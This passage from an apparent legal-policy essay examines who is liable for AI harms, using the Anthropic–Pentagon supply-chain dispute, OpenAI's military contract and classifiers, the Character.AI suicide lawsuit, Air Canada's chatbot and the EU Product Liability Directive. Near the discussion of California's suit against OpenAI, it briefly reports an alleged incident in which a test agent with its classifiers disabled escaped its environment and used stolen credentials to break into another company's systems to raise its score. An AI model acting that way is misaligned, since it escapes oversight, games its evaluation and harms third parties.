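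The different wording of the statutes could explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected the contract term. That explains well why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but it explains the designation less well, because Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk.

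On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, since the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

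Excluding Claude from supply contracts does not necessarily keep its work out of military systems. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Judge Lin that, under the older statute's designation, a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon really feared a poisoned model, it should also have worried about the code it writes.

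### Who answers for a lawful use

The government starts from democratic authority. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and the president and the Pentagon answer for what it does. In a post quoted by Fox News, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that "operational control" belongs to the president and the Pentagon and "not a tech company". On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part in a decision that nobody elected it to make. Meta's Nick Clegg had likewise left responsibility for military use to states.

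The government adds that a supplier able to alter its model is a risk. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that companies may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a company that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what its product will do. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal, is right that this uncertainty can be dangerous, because a unit that has planned an operation around Claude can't replace it in an hour.

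Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but it bases its limits partly on what it knows about its models. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of what the models can do and how they fail. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where one mistake could kill people. It also warned that existing law was not written for surveillance with AI, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

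According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. That answers much of Thayer's argument, since a buyer who knows the limits in advance can choose another supplier before anyone's life depends on the product. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

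Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of argument, however. The claim about reliability resembles an aircraft maker's limit on how much a plane can carry. The maker knows the product best, the buyer can test the claim, and the limit should change when the product improves. The objection to mass surveillance is also partly about reliability, but it is mostly a view about what a democracy should do. Like any company, Anthropic is entitled to refuse to sell for that reason, but knowing how Claude works gives it no special authority on the question.

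The government's phrase "all lawful uses" has its own weakness, because the Pentagon's lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a secret programme is lawful, and outsiders may not find out for years. A contract with no other limit therefore relies on the user to restrain itself. Disclosing its limits did not help Anthropic, whereas the federal neutrality rules for chatbots treat disclosure as a partial defence.

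The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic's limits would have worked. Michael declared that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic has described its limits as covering broad areas of use, with no role for the company in operational decisions. Granting exceptions by phone would almost certainly have given it such a role. Under a fixed rule, commanders know in advance what is allowed, and the company is responsible only for the rule. A supplier that also approves particular strikes or searches shares responsibility for those decisions.

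### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the announcement against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms.

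OpenAI backs its contract with safeguards that it runs itself.

| Safeguard | Kind | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Contract term | The Pentagon writes much of the policy; OpenAI can terminate for a breach |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Contract term | The Pentagon has to comply; OpenAI can terminate for a breach |
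| Models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field | Technical design | OpenAI |
| Classifiers that check whether the limits are respected | Technical | OpenAI, which runs and updates them |
| Safety training | In the weights | OpenAI |
| Engineers and researchers with security clearances | People | OpenAI employs them; the government clears them |

The weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon can change. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the clause. But in the wording that OpenAI published, the only dated rule is a 2023 directive on testing autonomous systems. The ban applies wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, it could argue that the ban now covered less.

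The terms on surveillance are stronger. An addition made on 2 March prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. US agencies have bought such data without warrants. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the addition covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it does not address Amodei's concern that a model may gather more than its user intended.

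OpenAI is confident that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need to run a model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signals. A drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in the cloud, and then the protection would come from OpenAI's classifiers and the contract.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards are better than Anthropic's because other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangements "safety theater" in an internal message, and apologised for it after it leaked. But Judge Lin's findings support OpenAI on technical control. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual, and it had no means of enforcing them.

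The Pentagon therefore accepted OpenAI, which has more technical control over its model than Anthropic, the supplier the Pentagon designated as a risk. The D.C. Circuit majority took "deny" to mean "decline to allow", and blocking a lawful request with a classifier fits that definition. OpenAI's best answer is that the Pentagon agreed to the classifiers. But the Pentagon also tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for about two years before objecting, so prior agreement may protect OpenAI less than it seems to.

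### The same model in two set-ups

Whether a developer or its customer should answer for a misuse depends on who could have prevented it. Suppose the Pentagon uses a model through a cloud that the developer controls, and also installs an identical copy on a closed network, as it does with Claude Gov.

| Power | Served by the developer | Installed on a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing prompts and answers | Developer, as far as the contract allows | Customer |
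| Filtering requests | Developer | Customer, if it adds a filter |
| Training the model to refuse | Developer, who can replace the model | Developer, but only before delivery |
| Correcting a fault | Developer | Developer trains a new model; customer tests it and decides whether to install it |
| Switching the model off | Developer or customer | Customer |
| Checking that the contract limits are respected | Both | Customer |

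Suppose an analyst breaches the contract by using the model and phone location data to build files on thousands of people in Ohio. If the developer hosts the model, its classifiers may detect the pattern within hours. A developer that saw the alerts and did nothing would share the blame for the surveillance that followed, because the developer could have stopped it. It would also be to blame if it carelessly tightened a filter and blocked a legitimate search for a kidnapped soldier.

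On the closed network, the model may still refuse because of its training. If it complies, Anthropic will probably never know. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The scores may be evidence of misuse, but only the Pentagon can act on them. If the model complies, then, the analyst and the Pentagon are responsible for the surveillance, and Anthropic has to trust the Pentagon to follow its ban.

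Anthropic has told the appeals court, in its own defence, that it can't control how the military uses the model (MLex, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, but it also means that the company's two limits protect people only if the Pentagon respects them.

Responsibility is divided differently when the fault is in the weights. Suppose the model mistakes buses for missile launchers in overhead images. The developer is responsible for the error in both set-ups because it trained the model, and it should warn its customers if it knows about the error. If the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw the model the same day and is responsible for any delay. On the closed network, it can warn the Pentagon and train a replacement, but a commander decides whether to keep using the old version until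 the replacement is ready.

A developer is responsible for reasonably using each power it keeps, and each power it gives up leaves more responsibility with the user. But the developer is also responsible for choosing to give up control. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause while believing that Claude could not safely choose targets, the lack of an off switch would not have excused it.

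The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers a reason to give up control, because any restriction they can enforce could count as a way to "deny" the military a lawful use. If suppliers respond by handing over models without filters or monitoring, the public would depend on military lawyers, inspectors and Congress to discover misuse that a developer's engineers might have noticed first.

### What European law and the law of war add

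The EU's AI Act would not settle a dispute like this one, even in Europe. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Act's duties on providers and deployers do not apply to those systems, and EU countries remain responsible for their own national security. A German army command that used a general assistant to rank targets would need no conformity assessment for that use.

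The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so the Act can apply to one customer's use of a model but not to another's use of the same weights. If a police force took over the army's system to look for suspects, the Act would cover that use. A supplier that sells one system to both armies and civilian employers must comply for the civilian market. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so a developer that sells to an army still has separate duties for any general-purpose model it offers in the EU.

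Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever tools they use. People who plan an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander can also be guilty of a crime committed by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A model is not a subordinate in this sense. If it picks the wrong target and no person was reckless or intended the harm, the state may owe reparation without any individual having committed a crime.

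These rules do not cover surveillance of Americans at home, which depends on the US Constitution and statutes. They do not require a supplier to approve each use of its model, but they make the supplier's knowledge important, because commanders who can't see how a model chooses targets need to know how often it fails before they can take proper precautions. Anthropic told the Pentagon in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If a commander used Claude that way and it killed civilians, the warning would make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

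## A customised chatbot that harms its user: American courts and European product liability

In civil claims for compensation, courts often consider what each company could have foreseen, so a developer's knowledge of its model's faults matters there as well as in military cases. The best-known American lawsuit over a customised chatbot concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the characters, its two founders and Google.

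The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide which of them was responsible. A revised EU law on defective products will let people with similar injuries claim from several companies at once if the product reaches the market on or after 9 December 2026.

### The characters as a product

Character A.I. is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as a teacher, an interviewer or a figure from a television series. Users can make their own characters, which they can share, by typing a name, a description and a definition. The definition works much like a system prompt because it gives a shared language model a new personality without retraining it.

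Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. Another character he used was labelled a licensed therapist. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. These details come from Garcia's complaint, which a judge has to accept as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed the other claims to proceed, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. Strict product liability is especially useful to injured people because they have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker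 was careless.

Character Technologies, which runs the app, argued that it provided a service rather than a product. American courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and have rejected claims that a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book led someone to violence. Conway relied on an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone who blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed.

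Conway applied the same distinction to Character A.I., treating it as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The defects Garcia cited included the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits like stuttering. The ruling is narrower than treating an entire chatbot as a product, which is how Hilbert (2026) describes it in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

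The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a persona, because the words that create the persona also determine how the software behaves. If a company instructs its model never to admit that it is a machine, a complaint about that instruction is about design, much like a complaint about a missing age check. A complaint that a fictional queen's declaration of love put a harmful idea into a boy's head is closer to a complaint about expression. Garcia's case included both types, and a trial would have had to separate them.

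The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the words were speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games without explaining whose message a language model's words express. Conway left the question open for later in the case, and other companies can still raise it.

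To claim negligence, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty. In Florida, a duty to prevent someone's suicide usually depends on having custody of that person, and the defendants never had custody of Sewell. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Conway found that releasing the app could meet both conditions.

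A company might try to blame the users who wrote its characters. Garcia anticipated this defence in her complaint, alleging that custom characters depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data. A hobbyist who writes a short description of a queen has not decided that the app will admit 12-year-olds or that its characters will insist they are real people.

### Why Google stayed in the case

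Google did not run the app. According to the complaint, the founders of the company that did, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as Google engineers. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the start-up's model, and Google rehired both founders.

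Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

The rule suits general-purpose models well, because such a model may be reasonably safe on its own and dangerous only when a customer gives it a particular persona. A developer that sells access but takes no part in the customer's product would usually escape liability for the resulting harm, while one that helps tune the model for a romantic companion app probably would not.

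Garcia alleged that engineers had invented and first built the app's underlying model at Google. Conway noted that if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had published, Google had not supplied a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, so Conway let the claim proceed. By this reasoning, publishing a research method doesn't make a company a supplier. Publishing weights could be different, because the weights themselves become part of the finished product.

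The finding on substantial participation is less convincing. Conway based it on Google's supply of cloud services and specialised chips, without which, according to the complaint, the app could not have existed. But renting out computers is different from helping to decide how a model should behave inside an app. In an earlier case that Conway cited, the court found that a manufacturer that designed car seats with the carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google took part in the design.

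Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires that the supplier actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that it helped substantially. The evidence that Google knew was its internal research, in which employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. On substantial help, Conway contrasted Google's tailored services with those in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the social networks had offered terrorists only what they offered everyone.

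Internal warnings about a product can therefore count against a supplier that goes on to help a customer build it. Choosing not to investigate would not make a supplier safer under the Florida rule for components, which does not require knowledge. A supplier is in a better position if it passes its warnings on to customers.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson said Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer.

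Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before either side could prove its case. A filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the agreement, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the settlement was "in principle" and also covered other families' cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

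Conway's order therefore shows that one trial judge thought the component theory worth hearing. The order did not decide whether Google supplied a component, whether the app was defective, or whether either caused Sewell's death.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada was the only defendant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a smaller Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline did not allow this and refused to refund the difference.

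Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from an agent, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission", as quoted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the information the chatbot gave customers. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

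Moffatt did not have to find out whether the mistake came from the model's weights, an outdated document or a badly written prompt. Negligent misrepresentation concerns a business's statements to its own customers, and Air Canada had chosen to make those statements through a chatbot. If another company supplied the chatbot, the airline could seek reimbursement under its contract with that company. This result is sensible for a small financial loss, because few passengers would spend months tracing a software supply chain to recover a few hundred dollars. It would help a seriously injured user much less if the business using the chatbot could not afford to pay for the injury.

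A supplier can also be liable alongside its customers even if it did not make a defective component. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the agent of the employers who used it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the ruling this way, while Hilbert describes it less accurately as holding a company liable for its AI agent. A hiring tool's vendor could therefore face a discrimination claim in the United States even if an employer made the final decisions.

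### A public lawsuit and two American rules

Garcia and Moffatt each had to show a personal loss. A state can sue to protect the public, as California did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and made misleading public statements about safety. The case follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face.

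Hilbert describes what appears to be the same incident. The operator switched off an agent's safety classifiers to measure its raw abilities on a security test. To get a higher score, the agent broke out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems. If that account is right, the developer chose the dangerous configuration itself, and there was no integrator to share the blame. The lawsuit could therefore extend a developer's responsibility to how it configures a model during testing, before any customer has used it. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

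California has also ruled out the sort of defence that Air Canada tried. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. AB 316, the bill that added the section, became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

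The three verbs cover nearly everyone in the supply chain, so a California court doesn't need to decide whether an integrator that rewrites a prompt has modified the system or only used it. The section removes one defence but does not make anyone liable. A plaintiff still has to establish a claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. An integrator can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it can blame the developer for training the model badly, and the developer can blame the integrator's prompt.

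The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. As introduced, it would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose. A business that turned a general assistant into a companion for children could then owe the same compensation as if it had trained the model. The bill does not appear to have become law, so plaintiffs still have to rely on state law, as Garcia did.

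### The same injury under the EU's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, goes further by defining AI software as a product and specifying which companies can be liable for it. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December that year. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products.

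The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes liability regardless of fault. Its preamble specifies that software, including AI systems, counts as a product even if people use it through the cloud, and it treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Character Technologies' argument that it offered only a service would therefore fail.

Information is not a product, though, and the preamble gives e-books and media files as examples of information. A chatbot company might argue that its chatbot's harmful sentences are information too. That argument would be weak against a complaint about missing age checks or a persona that never breaks character, because those are features of the software. It would be stronger for someone who sells a persona as a text file for buyers to paste into their own chatbots.

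Suppose that in 2027 a 15-year-old in Lyon becomes severely depressed after months of using a companion app. A developer trained the model behind the app, a modifier fine-tuned it to sound affectionate, and an integrator built the app and wrote a prompt instructing the model to stay in character and prolong every conversation. All three businesses are based in the EU.

| Company | When it is liable | A likely defence |
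|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The app is defective, whether because of its own design or because of a component it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Developer | The model is defective and made the app defective | The defect is attributable to the design of the app, such as its prompt |
| Modifier | Its fine-tuned model is defective and made the app defective | The defect lies in a part of the model that the fine-tuning did not affect |

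A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. Foreseeable use includes the careless behaviour of children. The integrator could not protect itself by adding a line saying that the characters aren't real, because under the preamble a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. It also could not plead that the model behaved unexpectedly, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. California's AB 316 has a similar effect.

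The test is particularly strict for products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, because a court must consider any failure to do so. An AI filter that a school buys to catch threats against pupils arguably belongs in this group. If the filter missed a threat and a pupil was injured, the software firm could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because a third party's actions do not reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product.

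For a company in Google's position, the EU rule is narrower than Florida's. The Directive makes a component's manufacturer liable only if the component is defective, and has no separate rule for a supplier that helped to integrate a sound one. The owner of cloud servers that work properly would not be liable, even if the app depended heavily on them. The developer of a model has less protection, because a court must also consider the effect of other products that customers will foreseeably use with it. If a model's safety training reliably fails when a prompt assigns it a romantic persona, and companion apps are an obvious use for the model, the model may be defective.

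The injured teenager would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult without seeing the prompt or the training data. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from what they have. If the integrator failed to disclose its prompt, the court would presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the teenager shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

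Camargo identified the problem that outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its weights or its configuration shaped them. These rules largely overcome it, because the integrator is liable for the whole app in either case, so the teenager doesn't have to know. The companies, which have the logs, can argue about the cause among themselves. Hilbert recommends a similar presumption for American courts, where a plaintiff may have to show which design decision in a very large model caused the harm.

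### Whether a new prompt is a defect or a substantial modification

The Directive does not mention prompts, but a prompt can make a product defective because the test applies to the finished product and not only to the weights. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, unless the defect is due to software under its control. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. An integrator that runs its own app can change the prompt at any time, so it is responsible for each version, including one where it added a dangerous instruction after launch.

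A new prompt may also be a substantial modification. If a product safety law defines the term, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. If no such law sets a threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The preamble suggests that a changed risk profile is enough, but the article requires both conditions and should prevail.

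If a company sells a homework tutor that runs on a general model, adding "answer in French" to the prompt is not a substantial modification. Telling the model to act as the pupil's girlfriend almost certainly is, because it gives the product a new purpose and exposes children to a new risk. An instruction to keep pupils talking for as long as possible is harder to classify, because the product is still a tutor. The answer may depend on whether the company considered compulsive use when it first assessed the risks.

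When the manufacturer itself substantially modifies a product, the law treats the result as a new product, and the ten-year period after which claims expire starts again. A chatbot launched in 2024 would probably also move from the 1985 directive to the new one if its manufacturer substantially modified it in 2027, even if the weights stayed the same.

If someone else makes the modification outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product commercially, that person becomes liable as its manufacturer. This would apply to a chain of private schools that licensed the tutor, secretly rewrote its prompt to create the girlfriend persona and offered the result to pupils. If sued, the vendor could argue that the tutor was safe at the time of sale.

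If the vendor agreed to the rewriting, however, it would remain liable for the resulting defect, because a modification that the manufacturer authorises or consents to is within its control. Under the preamble, a company doesn't consent to someone connecting another component merely by making this technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A similar limit would make sense for prompts, but a vendor that advertises a box labelled "write your own personality" has done more than make rewriting possible.

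The same reasoning applies to Character A.I.'s custom characters. A private user who writes one for fun does not become a manufacturer, because they do not supply a product in the course of a business. The company invites users to write characters and runs them on its own servers, so it would find it very hard to argue that the characters were outside its control.

### Published weights and companies outside the EU

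The developer of the model in the Lyon case might not be liable if it had published the weights. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects, so an integrator that downloads a university's open model takes on the whole risk of defects in the weights.

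The position of a large company that publishes a model free of charge is less clear. Putting software on an open repository counts as supplying it to the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, which includes supply in exchange for a price or for most uses of personal data. Meta charges nothing for Llama 4, but it publishes its models partly to strengthen its business, and any personal data it collects from people who download them could also make the release commercial. The licence creates another problem for Meta. The preamble describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, modify and share, but Llama 4's licence forbids a long list of uses, so the model may not qualify even if its release is non-commercial.

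If a release does count as commercial, the definition of control, read literally, would make a developer liable for a defect that a stranger introduced by fine-tuning its weights. Under that definition, a manufacturer that authorises a modification keeps the product within its control, and the Apache and MIT licences expressly allow everyone to modify the software. A court would probably require consent to a particular modification, since a developer can't assess changes it doesn't know about.

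The licences' disclaimers would not protect a manufacturer from an injured user's claim. Under the Directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, even if that person clicked to accept the terms.

When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. An online marketplace can be liable in the same way if it presents a product as though it were the supplier. An app store might therefore have to compensate a child harmed by a companion app from an anonymous seller.

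### Harms the Directive does not cover

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Personal injury includes damage to mental health, but only if it is medically recognised, so being upset by a chatbot is not enough. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose business suffers because of a faulty chatbot has to rely on its contract or on other national laws.

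Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the Directive. Moffatt could not have used it to recover the price of a fare, and a job applicant whom a biased hiring tool had wrongly rejected could not use it to claim compensation for the rejection. Both would need consumer, contract or equality law, which the Directive leaves in place.

Political bias isn't covered either. If a chatbot misleads its users about Taiwan or flatters a government, it harms public debate or people's understanding, and nobody can claim compensation for that as an injury. The people in Grok's sexualised images couldn't claim under the Directive for the invasion of privacy alone, but any of them who developed a medically recognised illness might be able to claim if a court found the image tool defective.

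### Who pays when one company is insolvent

Suppose the court finds the developer, the modifier and the integrator liable to the teenager in Lyon, whose losses come to €1,000,000. As between the companies, the developer is responsible for 20% of the harm, the modifier for 30% and the integrator for 50%. The modifier is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under separate liability, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays €200,000 and the integrator €500,000, so the teenager receives €700,000 and bears the missing €300,000.

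The Directive instead requires joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole amount from any one of the liable companies. The teenager could collect the full €1,000,000 from either the integrator or the developer, without pursuing the modifier. Whichever company paid could then seek contributions from the others.

The Directive leaves those contributions to national law. One option is to spread the missing share in proportion to the remaining ones, which are 20 and 50, or two-sevenths and five-sevenths of their total:

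- Developer: €200,000 + (2/7 × €300,000) ≈ €286,000
- Integrator: €500,000 + (5/7 × €300,000) ≈ €714,000

If national law instead limits each contribution to a company's original share, the result depends on whom the teenager chooses to sue.

| Rule | Teenager receives | Developer bears | Integrator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | €700,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 |
| Joint liability, missing share spread in proportion | €1,000,000 | About €286,000 | About €714,000 |
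| Joint liability, integrator pays and recovers only the developer's 20% | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| Joint liability, developer pays and recovers only the integrator's 50% | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Joint liability, developer exempt as a non-commercial open-source supplier | €1,000,000 | Nothing | €1,000,000 |

Joint liability can cost a company far more than its share. If the integrator also failed, the developer would owe €1,000,000 for 20% of the harm. But without joint liability, the loss would stay with an injured teenager, who had no say in which companies worked together. The integrator at least chose its suppliers and could have checked their finances or asked for proof of insurance. This argument is weaker against a developer whose model reached the integrator through a modifier it had never dealt with.

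The percentages are also much less certain than they look. xAI's engineers could show that Grok's offensive posts depended on particular instructions by removing them and running the model again. In the Lyon case, the same experiment might show that removing the prompt stopped the harmful conversations, and that restoring the weights the modifier had changed also stopped them. The prompt and the changed weights would then both have been necessary, and the experiment would not show whether the modifier's share was 30% or 60%. Hilbert would divide responsibility according to how specifically each company intended the behaviour and how well it could foresee the harm, and would use joint liability when the contributions can't be separated. That helps a court rank the companies but doesn't tell it what percentage to assign to each.

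An integrator can agree by contract not to seek a contribution from a micro or small company that supplied defective software, and the Directive expressly gives effect to such a waiver. For larger suppliers, the effect of a similar promise depends on national law. An integrator that buys a fine-tuned model from a two-person firm may have to pay that firm's share of any damages because it waived its right to a contribution or because the firm has no money.

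## What the cases share and where they differ

Joint liability determines who pays an injured person first, but each company's final share depends on why it should be responsible. The reasons differ across the seven cases. The table shows who decided how the model would behave, whether by configuring or retraining it, and which test determined who was responsible.

| Case | Who decided how the model would behave | Did anyone change the weights? | Who has to answer | Test |
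|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool (EU) | The firm that wrote the prompt template | No | The firm, as provider | Purpose |
| Emotion reading and sexual images (EU) | The employer; xAI and X | No | The employer; a provider with inadequate safeguards | Purpose; foreseeability |
| Grok's political answers (US) | xAI | No | xAI, but only to public opinion; federal suppliers, to the agency | Contract |
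| DeepSeek-R1 | Perplexity, Microsoft, and Huawei with Zhejiang University | Yes | In China, whoever runs the public service; in the EU, perhaps only DeepSeek | Control of the service; compute |
| Llama | The militaries' researchers and contractors | Yes | The user on paper, nobody in practice | Contract |
| Claude | The Pentagon, within Anthropic's limits | No | Anthropic, for insisting on the limits | Contract, then control |
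| Companion chatbot | Character Technologies, with users who wrote characters | No | Character Technologies, its founders and Google, who settled | Foreseeability and control |

In the two cases where somebody retrained a model, the rules mostly did not reach the people who did it. Perplexity and Microsoft stayed far below the EU's computation threshold, and Meta had no practical way to pursue the Chinese researchers. The firm that wrote a hiring prompt took on many duties without changing the model's weights. The difference makes some sense, because the prompt determines who gets an interview, whereas a retrained model affects nobody until someone uses it. But it means the size of a technical change does not reliably indicate who will be held responsible for it.

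All the tests except computation concern what a company intended, knew, promised or could do. Wang and colleagues explain that regulators use computation anyway because the many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical properties such as size and computation. These properties are easy to define and measure but are often poor indicators of harm. The computation test would not follow from the main theories of responsibility.

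### Whoever chose the configuration

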